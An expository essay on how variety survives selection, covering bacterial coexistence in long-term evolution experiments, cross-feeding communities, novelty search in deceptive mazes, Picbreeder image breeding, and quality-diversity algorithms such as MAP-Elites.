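In 1988, the American biologist Richard Lenski started the long-term evolution experiment (LTEE) with 12 populations of *E. coli* in well-mixed flasks. Every day, someone transfers about 1% of each population to fresh medium with a small amount of glucose. Lenski writes on the LTEE's website that he chose a simple environment to limit the opportunity for complex ecology, but that the bacteria "have proven me wrong".

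Good, McDonald and colleagues (2017), in *The dynamics of molecular evolution over 60,000 generations*, sequenced samples taken every 500 generations. In most populations, they found lineages that coexisted for long periods while each kept evolving. Markov (2017), in *Evolution in an unchanging environment*, reports such coexistence in at least nine of the 12 populations.

*Correlated Allele Frequency Changes Reveal Clonal Structure and Selection* reports that in some populations the lineages coexisted for over 10,000 generations while new mutations kept taking over within each lineage. If a mutation can take over its own lineage but not the whole population, something is probably protecting the other lineage. This is a reason to doubt that the lineages were just evenly matched and coexisted through clonal interference, in which a useful mutation in one lineage delays its rival's win.

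In the best-known case, two types, called L and S after their large and small colonies, lived together for more than 14,000 generations. *Coexisting ecotypes in long-term evolution emerged from interacting trade-offs* (Mukherjee, Ealy and colleagues, 2023) explains this by two trade-offs. Cells that grow faster on glucose excrete more acetate, and they also take longer to start feeding on acetate once the glucose has run out. A slower-growing type that switches quickly can therefore live on the acetate that the faster type excretes.

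In another population, one lineage evolved the ability to feed on citrate after 31,000 generations, though the medium had contained it all along. Turner, Blount and colleagues (2023), in *Evolution of a cross-feeding interaction following a key innovation*, found that the citrate eaters released other compounds, including succinate, fumarate and malate. Both the citrate eaters and the lineage that couldn't use citrate evolved to grow on these compounds, so a system that had started with one limiting resource now had at least five.

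Coexistence wasn't always permanent. *Adaptation, Clonal Interference, and Frequency-Dependent Interactions* (Maddamsetti, Lenski and Barrick, 2015) describes two lineages that shared a flask for more than 6,000 generations until one accumulated enough beneficial mutations to eliminate the other. Coexistence could also be slow to appear. *Molecular Evolutionary Dynamics of Energy Limited Microorganisms* reports that new coexisting lineages took about 16,000 generations on average to emerge in the LTEE. It also describes a separate experiment in well-mixed flasks, where none appeared within about 3,000 generations.

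Some of these populations could also replace a lost type. Ascensao, Denk and colleagues (2024), in *Rediversification following ecotype isolation reveals hidden adaptive potential*, isolated one type from a coexisting pair and let it evolve alone. It consistently split into two types again. The new type filled the lost one's niche and grew much like it, but differed in other ways, such as how it survived after the food ran out.

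### Many species on one carbon source

In 2018, a team that included researchers at Boston University and Yale started with whole natural communities instead of a single strain. They collected 12 samples of microbes from soil and leaves, each containing between 110 and 1,290 distinct genetic sequences, a rough stand-in for species. They grew the microbes with glucose as the only added source of carbon and transferred a little under 1% to fresh medium every 48 hours. They made 12 transfers, which allowed about 84 generations.

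Most of the original variety disappeared, but the communities grown on glucose settled at between 4 and 17 sequences, whereas the simplest version of competitive exclusion predicts a single surviving species in each flask. On citrate, 4 to 22 sequences survived, and on leucine, 6 to 22. Communities on the same carbon source had similar proportions of the major bacterial families, but the particular species often differed, even between flasks that started from the same sample.

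To find out how the species coexisted, the team isolated four from one glucose community. They let each grow alone until the glucose was gone, filtered out the cells and fed the leftover liquid to the others. Every species grew on the waste of every other, about as well as on glucose. When the team regrew 95 of the communities, the glucose ran out within 24 hours, but growth on the waste added about 25% more biomass. In a computer model without waste, the species that took up the resource fastest eliminated all the others. When the model included waste that other species could eat, many species survived.

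Eighty-four generations is short compared with the LTEE, so some of the survivors might have disappeared later. But other researchers have since found similar results. In *Cross-feeding enables robust coexistence between four bacterial species*, Sulheim, Teixeira and colleagues (2026) kept the same four species together in 31 environments with only one or two carbon sources each. They tested and ruled out other explanations before attributing the result to cross-feeding, in which one organism lives on another's waste, and to differences in the resources each species used.

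### Growth when rare

In cross-feeding, one type eats the main resource and releases a by-product that a second type can use. The second type can then spread even if it is worse at using the main resource. As it becomes common, there are fewer producers for each consumer and its food runs short, so it stops spreading before it drives out the producers. This is frequency-dependent selection, in which a type's fitness depends on how common it is. It protects variety when types do better as they become rarer, as here, but speeds up the loss of variety when they do better as they become more common.

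Two types coexist stably when each one outgrows the other when it is rare. Suppose a glucose type always grows at a rate of 1.0 and an acetate type grows at $0.8 + 0.5g$, where $g$ is the share of the glucose type. The acetate type's rate rises with $g$ because more glucose eaters mean more acetate.

| Share of glucose type | Growth of glucose type | Growth of acetate type | Average growth |
|---|---|---|---|
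| 0.99 | 1.000 | 1.295 | 1.003 |
| 0.70 | 1.000 | 1.150 | 1.045 |
| 0.40 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 0.10 | 1.000 | 0.850 | 0.865 |
| 0.01 | 1.000 | 0.805 | 0.807 |

The acetate type increases its share of the population when it is rare (top row), and so does the glucose type (bottom row). The two types grow equally fast when the glucose type makes up 40% of the population, and selection returns the population to that point from either side. The effective number of types there is 1.96, close to the maximum of 2.

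Stronger selection doesn't remove either type in this model. If every difference in growth rate doubles, the population still settles at 40% glucose type under the replicator equation, only faster. A lasting improvement in one type can eliminate the other. If a mutation adds 0.1 to the glucose type's growth rate, its share at balance rises to 60%. If the mutation adds 0.3 or more, the acetate type can no longer grow when rare and dies out. Something like this may have happened in the LTEE population that lost a lineage after 6,000 generations.

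Frequency dependence is common but often too weak to preserve a type. Ascensao, Abedi and colleagues (2026), in *Frequency-dependent fitness effects are ubiquitous*, tested pairs of strains from the early LTEE and found it in about 80% of them. In most cases, a strain's advantage shrank as the strain became common. But if the advantage only falls from 10% to 5%, the better strain still takes over. The weaker strain persists only if that advantage disappears or reverses.

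Bacterial strains can coexist even without the cycle of plenty and hunger that daily transfers create. In *Ex Uno Plures*, three strains descended from a single *E. coli* clone persisted together in a chemostat, a vessel with a steady inflow of nutrients and outflow of used medium.

### Whether these cases have a single objective

A defender of the strong claim can reply that none of these flasks had a single objective. In the example of the glucose and acetate types, selection doesn't consistently raise even the average growth rate. If the glucose type starts at 99%, the average rises from 1.003 to 1.045 as the acetate type spreads, then falls to 1.000 as it spreads further. The bacteria also changed the conditions that determined their fitness. On this view, what selection favored kept changing, so the experiments don't match the situation that the strong claim describes.

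The objection is right that the fixed-fitness proof doesn't cover these cases, but the rule for success never changed. Cells that left more descendants made up more of the next flask. Lenski did nothing to reward cells for being different, whereas Ulrich and Thiele designed their algorithm to produce variety.

Changing fitness doesn't distinguish cases where one type wins from cases where several survive, either. Tilman's algae lowered the silicate level as they multiplied, which slowed their own growth and their competitors'. *Density-dependent selection and the limits of relative fitness* (Bertram and Masel, 2017) makes a similar point about crowding, since fitness can depend on population density, which selection can change. If changing fitness disqualifies the bacteria, it also disqualifies the algae, which are some of the best evidence for the strong claim. A defender could answer that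 one number, $R^*$, still determined which alga won, but it did so only because the winner's effect on the water didn't give the loser a way to grow.

Whether the strong claim holds therefore depends on what "single objective" means. If it means one consistent rule for success, the bacteria are a counterexample. If it means that a type's score doesn't depend on its rivals, the claim is true almost by definition, with exceptions for exact ties, separated populations and a steady supply of new variants. But the claim doesn't help determine whether scores in a particular population depend on rivals.

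Growth when rare is a more useful condition because biologists can check it before they know the final outcome. They can add a little of each type to a population of the other and see whether it spreads, as the Oxford team did. The result holds only until the types evolve further, but the test could show that the conditional claim is wrong.

Some artificial objectives assign nearly fixed scores. For example, a program that gives each correct maths answer a reward of 1 doesn't lower that reward as the answer becomes more common among the samples. The proof that one type wins therefore applies better to this kind of training than to a flask of *E. coli*.

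## When the objective misleads the search: novelty search against objective search

A population that has settled on one type can get stuck at a local optimum and miss a much better solution. It may have to pass through lower-scoring variants to reach that solution, but selection for the objective tends to remove those variants first.

### A maze with a misleading score

Lehman and Stanley (2008), in *Exploiting Open-Endedness to Solve Problems Through the Search for Novelty*, tested whether an objective can mislead a search. They evolved simulated robots to cross mazes with dead ends in a limited time. A robot's score was 300 minus its distance from the goal when time ran out. In the harder of the two mazes, walls blocked the direct route, and the only open route led away from the goal before turning back toward it.

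Suppose one robot drives straight at the goal and stops in a dead end 20 units short of it, scoring 280. Another turns away, gets partway along the open route and finishes 100 units from the goal, scoring 200. Selection favours the first robot, although its descendants would have to back out of the dead end before they could get any closer. An objective is deceptive when improving the score leads the search away from the best solution, as it does here. The second robot is a stepping stone, an intermediate variant that may score badly but that later success depends on.

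Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, use "deceptive" more broadly, for any problem that a reasonable evolutionary algorithm won't solve in a reasonable time. That meaning is too loose to support a general claim about objectives, because it makes objective search fail on deceptive problems by definition. The narrower meaning is easier to test, because anyone who knows a route to the solution can score the steps along it and see whether the score falls.

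### The novelty search algorithm

Novelty search replaces the objective with a measure of how unusual a variant's behaviour is. The designer first chooses a behaviour description, a list of numbers that records what a variant did. For the maze robots, this was the point where each one finished. The algorithm then computes the novelty of a variant $x$ as its mean distance from its $k$ nearest neighbours:

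$$\rho(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \text{dist}(x, \mu_i),$$

where $\mu_i$ is the behaviour of the $i$-th nearest neighbour. Lehman and Stanley set $k$ to 15. If $k$ were 3, a robot in a crowded dead end with neighbours 1, 2 and 3 units away would have a novelty of 2. A robot alone in a distant corridor, with neighbours 30, 40 and 50 units away, would have a novelty of 40.

The neighbours come from the current population and from an archive of past behaviours. A behaviour enters the archive if its novelty is above a threshold, which rises when too many behaviours qualify and falls when none do. The archive makes the search less likely to go back and forth between the same places, because a place still counts as familiar after the robots that found it have died out. The algorithm mutates and recombines the most novel variants to produce the next generation, and the cycle repeats. It uses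 the distance to the goal only to check whether a robot has arrived.

Novelty search deliberately uses frequency-dependent selection. A corridor becomes less rewarding as more robots finish there, much as the acetate eaters in the flasks lost their advantage when they became common. Unlike the bacteria, the robots don't settle into a stable mixture of types, because the archive keeps old behaviours from becoming novel again. Novelty is still a single number that the algorithm tries to raise, so novelty search is a counterexample to the strong claim if we accept an objective whose scores depend on rivals.

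### Results in the mazes

Lehman and Stanley controlled the robots with small neural networks, which they evolved using NEAT (NeuroEvolution of Augmenting Topologies). NEAT starts with simple networks and gradually adds neurons and connections. They varied only the score, which was closeness to the goal, novelty, or a random number that made selection arbitrary. They ran each method 40 times per maze, with up to 250,000 robot trials per run.

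| Maze | Selection for | Successful runs out of 40 | Mean trials to success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | Novelty | 40 | 18,274 |
| Medium | Closeness to goal | 40 | 56,334 |
| Medium | Random score | 21 | – |
| Hard | Novelty | 39 | 35,109 |
| Hard | Closeness to goal | 3 | – |
| Hard | Random score | 4 | – |

In the hard maze, the objective was no more useful than a random number. The 2011 paper reports three successes for objective search in one place and four in another, but the comparison holds either way. In the medium maze, the objective did help, but novelty search was still about three times as fast and found simpler networks, with an average of 25 connections against 67 for objective search.

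These experiments simulated one kind of robot in two mazes that the researchers drew to be deceptive, so they don't show how often real objectives mislead. But the result doesn't seem to depend on NEAT. Lehman and Stanley report that Jean-Baptiste Mouret reproduced it in 2009 with a different evolutionary algorithm.

### The walking robot

The 2011 paper added a harder task. A simulated two-legged robot had 15 seconds to walk as far as it could, and its network sensed only whether each foot was touching the ground. Early robots fell over. Rewarding distance favoured the ones that fell furthest, even if others had begun to swing their legs in a way that could become a walk. Novelty search described each robot's behaviour by its position at each second, so falling in a new way counted as much as walking.

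Across 50 runs, novelty search produced robots that walked 4.04 metres on average, compared with 2.88 metres for objective search. The best robot from novelty search walked 13.7 metres, and the best from objective search walked 6.8 metres. About 80% of the novelty runs found a repeating gait, while more than 40% of the objective runs ended with robots that took fewer than four steps.

The advantage is smaller than in the hard maze, and the novelty results varied much more from run to run. Lehman and Stanley reported no runs with random selection for this task, so it is unclear how much of the distance is due to either kind of selection. Novelty search also used more information, since the objective was based only on where the robot finished. Lehman and Stanley reply that an objective couldn't use the intermediate positions without favouring a particular style of walking.

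### Choosing what counts as different

Novelty search needs someone to decide which differences matter, and a bad decision can ruin it. Lehman and Stanley removed two outer walls from the hard maze, so that robots could wander into the empty space outside. Novelty search then succeeded in only 5 of 100 runs, and objective search in 2. A robot could now count as novel by stopping at a new point outside the maze, which didn't help the search find a way through it.

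Making the description longer did much less harm. When it recorded 200 positions (400 numbers) along each robot's route, novelty search still solved the closed maze about as fast. This is probably because NEAT tries simple networks first, and simple networks can't produce most of the erratic routes that the longer description would count as new. Coarser descriptions also worked. Lehman and Stanley laid grids over the maze and treated all robots that finished in the same square as identical. Even with the worst grid, which had 16 squares, the search needed only about three times as many trials as with the original description.

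Novelty search did much worse when the researchers described each robot only by its score, which rewarded unusual scores instead of unusual places. This description grouped the wrong robots together, because a robot in a dead end looked the same as one on the open route at an equal distance from the goal. Novelty search then solved the hard maze in 11 of 40 runs, more than objective search but far fewer than the 39 it solved when they described robots by final position.

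Steijn Kistemaker and Shimon Whiteson studied this dependence in *Critical Factors in the Performance of Novelty Search* (2011). They analysed how behaviour descriptions represent variants with different chances of having a successful descendant, and their experiments supported the idea that this affects how well the search performs. But a designer who knew those chances would already know a good deal about the solution. Novelty search therefore still needs knowledge of the problem, though some of that knowledge goes into the description instead of the score.

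Stéphane Doncieux and colleagues made a more basic criticism in *Novelty Search: A Theoretical Perspective* (2019), arguing that in the long run novelty search behaves like uniform random sampling of the possible behaviours. If the goal takes up one-thousandth of the space of behaviours, uniform sampling needs about 1,000 tries on average to hit it. If removing the walls makes the space 100 times larger, the average rises to about 100,000. This would explain the failure in the open maze.

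Uniform sampling of behaviours is still hard to achieve by other means. Random networks are easy to generate, but most of them do much the same thing, such as driving into the nearest wall. Random selection in the hard maze had this problem. Real runs also end well before the limit that the theory describes. *Devising Effective Novelty Search Algorithms* (Gomes, Mariano and Christensen, 2015) measured how evenly novelty search covered six mazes, on a scale where 1 is perfectly even. The highest average was only about 0.65.

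### Novelty and the objective together

Gomes and colleagues also compared pure novelty search and pure objective search with several combinations of the two, using 30 runs in each maze. The mazes ranged from one with little deception to one with no outer boundary, where 99.5% of the reachable space was irrelevant to the goal. Two of the combinations succeeded significantly more often than either pure method. One added the novelty and objective scores with equal weight. The other kept variants that no rival beat on both measures at once, and it explored almost as evenly as pure novelty search.

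A third hybrid rewarded novelty only in robots with above-median scores. It beat pure novelty search in the less deceptive mazes but did worse in the highly deceptive ones. When the stepping stones score badly, a minimum score discards them before their novelty can count. Quality-diversity algorithms such as MAP-Elites combine novelty and performance differently, by looking for the best solution of each kind.

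The hybrids help to separate the claim that selection for an objective reduces diversity from the claim that the lost diversity stops the search from reaching the objective. The maze results make the two easy to confuse. In the medium maze, objective search crowded its robots around the dead ends, yet all 40 runs reached the goal, so the first claim can hold without the second. Diversity doesn't guarantee success either. Novelty search rarely solved the open maze, even though that maze offered endless new places to finish.

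In the hard maze, novelty search differed from objective search in that it dropped a misleading score and rewarded variety. Random selection also dropped the score but succeeded in only 4 runs, so most of novelty search's advantage must have come from rewarding variety. The hybrids support the same conclusion, since they kept the score and did better than objective search because they also rewarded variety. This is good evidence that lost diversity can cause failure, at least in mazes.

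Genetic diversity isn't enough, because a population can vary genetically while every robot ends up in the same dead end. NEAT protects new network structures by limiting how much they compete with established ones, and the objective runs that failed had this protection. More mutation didn't help either. Gomes and colleagues found that novelty search explored the mazes less evenly as they raised the mutation rate, with a correlation of −0.96 when they used NEAT.

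### Images that nobody was looking for

The other main evidence comes from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. A visitor saw 15 images, chose one or more as parents, and got a new generation of variations. Visitors could publish images they liked, and others could breed new ones from them. Secretan, Beato and colleagues (2011), in *Picbreeder*, counted over 7,000 published images from more than 140,000 generations of breeding. Some users had their own aims, but the site as a whole had no target. Its users found recognizable skulls, butterflies and cars, although most possible images of this type are shapeless blobs.

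Each image came from a small network that took the coordinates of a pixel and returned its brightness or colour. NEAT evolved these networks too, but people did the selecting instead of a score. Woolley and Stanley (2011), in *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, asked whether the same algorithm could find the images again if they became its objective. They chose six images as targets and scored each candidate by its resemblance to the target. They ran the algorithm 20 times for each target, for up to 30,000 generations per run, with 150 candidates per generation instead of the 15 used when people did the selecting.

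| Target | Successful runs out of 20 | Generations: original | Generations: as objective | Connections: original | Connections: as objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple pattern | 14 | 1 | 3,774 | 5 | 23.4 |
| Crescent | 11 | 12 | 3,500 | 7 | 26.4 |
| Eye | 1 | 12 | 4,840 | 16 | 24 |
| Warp | 0 | 5 | – | 12 | – |
| Butterfly | 0 | 90 | – | 75 | – |
| Skull | 0 | 74 | – | 57 | – |

The measure of resemblance worked when the search had little to discover. Given the right network structure for the simple pattern, the search found suitable connection strengths in 19 of 20 runs. The problem was that ancestors often look nothing like their descendants. The skull's ancestors included a crescent, a doughnut and a dish, and the eye's ancestors looked nothing like an eye for about seven generations. A more accurate measure of resemblance would have given these ancestors even lower scores.

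The comparison favors Picbreeder, because Woolley and Stanley chose targets that its users had already produced. Those users found the skull once, among thousands of images, and nobody tested how often a second group without a target would find it again. The chance is probably tiny. Woolley and Stanley accept that even a person would find it virtually impossible to breed the skull again from scratch, but argue that an evolutionary process should be judged by whether it keeps producing interesting things. That is a reasonable standard for a process meant to generate variety. But it means the experiment shows only that resemblance to the skull is a poor guide to finding it, not that searching without a target works better.

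The search method matters as well. Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, set the skull as an explicit target and reproduced it almost perfectly by gradient descent, which adjusts all of a network's connection strengths together to reduce its error. They first converted the evolved network into a layered one that suits this method. An objective can therefore mislead an algorithm that makes small random changes without misleading gradient descent.

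### Picbreeder with a model choosing

Picbreeder's variety might have come from the absence of a target or from the people who did the choosing. Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues (*In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness*, 2026) rebuilt the site with a vision-language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, in place of its users. They gave the model no target. In each session, it picked parents for 20 generations and then published an image. Each run had 2,000 sessions, and each setting had six runs.

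The team measured how closely the best-matching images depicted 1,824 everyday nouns, and how much the images varied in appearance and in the meaning of their captions. Higher scores are better on all three.

| Who chose | Match to nouns | Spread in appearance | Spread in meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.080 | 0.612 | 0.692 |
| Model, standard settings | 0.087 | 0.614 | 0.696 |
| Model, with 25% random actions | 0.088 | 0.638 | 0.717 |
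| Model, with 1,000 personalities | 0.088 | 0.665 | 0.734 |
| People | 0.089 | 0.681 | 0.730 |

With standard settings, the model's images were more recognizable than random ones but hardly more varied. It published dozens of near-copies of the same fox or fishbone. When it had access to its last ten steps, several runs filled up with pictures of soda can tops. Searching without a target is therefore not enough to preserve variety, because a single selector with consistent preferences can narrow a collection much as an objective does.

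To vary the model's tastes, the team gave it a randomly chosen personality at the start of each session, and a pool of 1,000 personalities brought the spread close to the human level. Part of this gain is misleading, because 10% to 20% of those images were noisy patterns that people can't interpret but that received varied captions. The spread measures also depend on how far apart the most distinct images are, so the number of near-copies between those images has little effect on them.

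### The inside of the network

Kumar and colleagues also claimed that the way a solution is found affects how it works internally. They compared the Picbreeder network that draws the skull with the one they had trained by gradient descent to copy it. Because each neuron responds to every pixel, they could display its activity as an image.

In the Picbreeder network, left-right symmetry appeared in the early layers, and separate neurons controlled features such as the eyes and mouth. Changing a single connection could open the mouth or make one eye wink. In the trained copy, the neurons showed a patchwork of irregular patterns, symmetry appeared only in the final output, and changing a connection usually distorted the whole skull. The team calls this second organization a "fractured entangled representation", because the network represents one concept in several disconnected places and mixes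 it with others. The team suggests that training for a fixed objective tends to produce such representations, including in large language models.

If they are right, optimization can destroy a kind of variety that no measure of outputs would detect. The two networks produce the same skull, but small changes to one produce many other plausible faces, while small changes to the other mostly damage the image. *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) extends the comparison to learning and reports that the better-organized networks are less likely to lose an old ability while learning a new one.

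The direct evidence is narrow. Kumar and colleagues analysed only three images in depth, the skull and two others, and their examples from language models are inconsistencies in behaviour that could have other causes. They did test whether the trained network might look more orderly in combinations of neurons than in single ones. The trained network's skull image still lost its shape when they tried such combinations, and when they changed many connections at once in random directions.

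The cause of the difference is less clear. The Picbreeder network evolved without a target, but it also grew from a simpler network, and people who liked symmetry chose its ancestors. Huizinga, Stanley and Clune (2017), in *The Emergence of Canalization and Evolvability in an Open-Ended, Interactive Evolutionary System*, had already found that Picbreeder networks were more modular than expected by chance, but they didn't compare them with networks evolved towards a target. Woolley and Stanley's oversized networks are better evidence against the objective because NEAT built those too, but they come from the simplest images. Stanley is an author of all these papers, so independent tests are especially useful.

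In the repetition with Gemini, the model bred a skull without human help, which Earle and colleagues show on a companion website, *The AI Picbreeder Experiment*. When they changed the skull's connections, it stayed recognizable and changed fairly smoothly, but no single connection controlled a feature as clear as the mouth. Its organization falls between that of the human-bred skull and that of the trained one. This suggests that breeding without a target accounts for part of the organization and human taste for another part, though the evidence is only one skull.

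Do, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, kept the target and gradient descent but changed the network. When they preserved the sparse wiring of a Picbreeder network and retrained its other connections from random values, some of the symmetry returned. They also trained a dense network and repeatedly removed neurons that duplicated others, reducing its connections from 5,477 to 343. The remaining neurons were visibly more orderly. Three standard ways of shrinking a network to the same size did not produce this order, but the new method worked well only at certain depths.

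None of the networks that Do and colleagues trained recovered the full organization of the originals. But with the same wiring and objective, an optimizer that fitted the target more closely produced better-organized networks. If strong optimization itself caused the disorder, we would expect a closer fit to produce worse-organized networks.

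## Quality-diversity algorithms: optimizing hard within many niches

Novelty search preserves variety by ignoring the objective, so it doesn't select for better designs of a kind it has already found. Quality-diversity algorithms keep the objective but make each candidate compete only with others of its kind, so a heavy robot doesn't have to outrun a light one to survive. *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (Mouret and Clune, 2015) describes the best-known of these algorithms, MAP-Elites, in detail.

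### MAP-Elites step by step

The user chooses a score, such as a robot's speed, and a few features in which the solutions should vary, such as height and weight. Together the features form the descriptor, which is equivalent to the behaviour description in novelty search. The user divides each feature into intervals to make a grid. Each cell holds at most one solution, the highest-scoring one found so far within that cell's intervals.

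The algorithm starts with random solutions and puts each in the cell that matches its features. It then repeatedly picks an occupied cell at random, makes a mutated copy of the solution there, and measures the copy's features and score. If the cell that matches the copy's features is empty, the copy goes in. If that cell is occupied, the copy replaces the occupant only if it scores higher, and otherwise the algorithm discards it.

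Suppose a grid has four cells and the search starts with three random robots, with speeds of 5, 3 and 1. The first two are light and short, so they share a cell and only the faster one stays.

| Step | Light, short | Light, tall | Heavy, short | Heavy, tall | Coverage | QD-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 5 | – | – | 1 | 50% | 6 |
| The 5 produces a light, tall robot with speed 2 | 5 | 2 | – | 1 | 75% | 8 |
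| The 2 produces a heavy, tall robot with speed 3 | 5 | 2 | – | 3 | 75% | 10 |
| The 3 produces a light, short robot with speed 4 | 5 | 2 | – | 3 | 75% | 10 |
| The 3 produces a light, short robot with speed 7 | 7 | 2 | – | 3 | 75% | 12 |

Coverage is the share of cells that hold a solution. The QD-score is the sum of the scores in the grid, adjusted so that none is negative. It rises when the search fills a new cell or finds a better solution for a filled one, which means that many mediocre solutions can produce the same QD-score as a few excellent ones. Researchers therefore usually report it alongside coverage and the best single score. The cell for heavy, short robots stays empty here, either because the search hasn't found one or because no such robot can exist.

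The fastest robot descends from the robot that scored 5, through the ones that scored 2 and 3. An algorithm that kept only the two fastest robots would have discarded the one that scored 2. MAP-Elites kept it because its cell was otherwise empty. In real runs, Mouret and Clune also found that the ancestors of good solutions often came from distant parts of the grid.

### Strong selection without an empty grid

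Selection within a cell is as strong as it can be, since a better solution always replaces the current one, no matter how small the improvement is. But a solution is removed only when a better one replaces it, so filled cells stay filled, and neither coverage nor the best score can fall.

The proof that selection leaves one type assumes that every type competes with the whole population. In MAP-Elites, solutions compete only with others in the same grid cell. Unlike the growth rates of the coexisting bacteria, a robot's speed doesn't depend on what else is in the grid, so MAP-Elites is a counterexample to the strong claim even if "single objective" means that scores don't depend on rivals. The user does build in the variety by drawing the grid, as a defender of the strong claim could point out, so local competition has to be one of the conditions in the conditional claim.

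The grid preserves only the differences it measures, so a full grid can still descend from very few starting solutions. When Mouret and Clune traced the ancestry of four randomly chosen solutions from one run, all four went back to the same random starting network. Hutchinson, Herrmann and Smith (2026), in *Discrete Gene Crossover Accelerates Solution Discovery in Quality-Diversity Algorithms*, note that solutions with different behaviour often share much of their genetic code.

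Local competition is older than MAP-Elites. In 1987 David Goldberg and Jon Richardson introduced fitness sharing, which divides a candidate's score by the number of candidates like it:

$$f_i' = \frac{f_i}{\sum_j s(d_{ij})}.$$

Here $s$ is 1 for identical candidates and falls to 0 beyond a chosen distance $d$. If 20 candidates sit on a peak with a score of 10, and 10 sit on a separate peak with a score of 5, every candidate has a shared score of 0.5, so neither group gains on the other. A lone candidate on a third peak with a score of 0.2 would still die out, but MAP-Elites would keep it if it had its own cell.

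A closer forerunner is novelty search with local competition, which Lehman and Stanley published in 2011. It rewards a candidate for novelty and for outperforming its 15 nearest neighbours. The neighbours change as the population moves, so it is hard to predict where the algorithm will concentrate its effort. MAP-Elites fixes the boundaries of its cells in advance and gives every occupied cell the same chance of producing the next candidate.

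### Gaits for a damaged robot

A collection of good solutions is useful when conditions change and the best one stops working. *Robots that can adapt like animals* (Cully, Clune and colleagues, 2014) tested this on a six-legged robot with 18 motors. The descriptor was the share of time each foot spent on the ground, rounded to one of five values, which gives $5^6 = 15{,}625$ cells. MAP-Elites filled about 13,000 of them with different gaits. This took 40 million simulated trials of an undamaged robot and about two weeks on a 16-core computer.

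The team then damaged the real robot, which had to find a gait that still worked. It first tried the gait that the map predicted would be fastest. If the map predicted 0.40 metres per second and the robot managed only 0.10, the algorithm lowered its prediction for that gait a lot and its predictions for similar gaits a little. It then picked the gait with the highest total of predicted speed and a small bonus for uncertainty. The search stopped when a tested gait reached at least 90% of the highest speed still predicted for any gait.

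Cully and colleagues tried four kinds of damage, from a shortened leg to two missing legs. The robot typically needed 8 trials and 66 seconds to recover. Its median speed afterwards was between 0.17 and 0.24 metres per second, depending on the damage. With a standard hand-designed gait, it reached only 0.03 to 0.05 metres per second.

They also removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered, running each version 480 times in simulation and taking off each leg in turn. Bayesian optimization is the predict-and-update procedure described above. Policy gradient makes small changes to a gait in whichever direction seems to increase speed.

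| Method | Speed after 17 trials (m/s) | Speed after 150 trials (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| Random choice from the map | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| Bayesian optimization in the map, without its predictions | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Policy gradient in the map | 0.13 | 0.23 |
| Bayesian optimization without a map | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Policy gradient without a map | 0.02 | 0.06 |

Trying gaits from the map at random worked far better than a sophisticated search without a map. But this comparison overstates how much variety helped, because the versions without a map also lacked the benefit of 40 million simulated trials. A fairer test would use the same computing time for ordinary optimization, then start the search from the single best gait. The hand-designed gait failed, which suggests that one good gait often isn't enough, but this is evidence from only one gait.

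The map also has to contain the right kind of variety. In a second experiment, an eight-jointed robot arm had to drop a ball into a bin after each of 14 kinds of damage. It succeeded in every run with 12 of them, but in only 60% and 80% of runs with the other two. Cully and colleagues explain that the arm positions needed in those two cases were outside the map. The descriptor recorded only where the gripper ended up, so the map held only one way of reaching each place.

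### Finding a better best solution

Keeping many solutions may help even a user who wants only one, if the others serve as stepping stones to it. Mouret and Clune tested this on small neural networks that had to detect patterns on both halves of an eight-pixel "retina". MAP-Elites sorted the networks into a grid by connection cost and modularity. Over 20 runs of each method, the best networks it found performed better than those found by novelty search with local competition or by an evolutionary algorithm that selected only for performance.

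Mouret and Clune got a different result when they evolved soft robots out of small blocks of muscle, bone and other tissue. MAP-Elites found many more kinds of good robot, but its fastest robots were not significantly faster than those from ordinary selection. They call all these data preliminary, and some of the soft-robot runs hadn't finished. In another robot experiment, Nordmoen and colleagues found that MAP-Elites produced the best walker and was the only one of three algorithms to fill every niche consistently (*MAP-Elites enables Powerful Stepping Stones and Diversity for Modular Robotics*, 2020).

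Woolley and Stanley had failed to re-evolve Picbreeder images by selecting for resemblance to them. Gaier, Asteroth and Mouret (2019) tried the same images with a quality-diversity algorithm, which matched them far better than objective-based search did, even though it still scored candidates by resemblance to the target. This result weakens the case against using targets, because at least part of Woolley and Stanley's failure came from making every candidate compete with every other, which removed odd-looking images before their descendants could come to resemble the target.

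The results of experiments like these depend on how well the researchers tune each algorithm. *Quality-Diversity Algorithms Can Provably Be Helpful for Optimization* (Qian, Xue and Wang, 2024) avoids this problem by proving how long each method takes on average. It compares MAP-Elites with a standard evolutionary algorithm that has the same population size and mutations. In the standard algorithm, a new candidate replaces the worst member of the whole population if it scores higher, while in MAP-Elites it competes only with the occupant of its cell.

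One of their problems was set cover, which asks for the collection of sets with the lowest total weight that together contain every element. Their example with 10 elements has one large set that contains everything and has weight 2,048, and ten small sets that each contain one element and have weight 1. The ten small sets are the best answer, with a total weight of 10. But incomplete collections receive a large penalty, so the large set scores better than any nine of the small ones. Once the standard algorithm holds only copies of the large set, it can improve only by dropping that set and adding all ten small ones in a single mutation.

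Qian and colleagues used the number of elements covered as the descriptor, so MAP-Elites keeps the lowest-cost collection for each number. It can add the small sets one at a time, and the tenth completes a collection that covers every element at a cost of 10, which replaces the large set.

| Problem | MAP-Elites, in polynomial expected time | Standard algorithm, on one constructed example |
|---|---|---|
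| Set cover with $m$ elements | Cost within $\ln m + 1$ times the lowest possible | Exponential expected time to get below $2^{m+1}/m$ times the lowest possible |
| Maximum coverage with at most $k$ sets | At least $1 - 1/e$, about 63%, of the best possible | Exponential expected time to get above about 50% |

With 10 elements, these factors for set cover are 3.3 and 205. In maximum coverage, the goal is to choose a limited number of sets that together contain as many elements as possible. The guarantee for MAP-Elites extends to other problems with diminishing returns, where adding an item helps less when the collection is larger.

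The exponential times are averages that come from extremely unlikely events. The set-cover proof assumes that one starting candidate is exactly the large set and that copies of it then fill the population. With 20 sets, the proof's formulas give this a probability of about $1.5 \times 10^{-21}$ and an average escape time of about $10^{26}$ evaluations. The proof therefore doesn't show that a typical run fails, although on this example it probably does, because any collection with the large set beats every incomplete collection without it.

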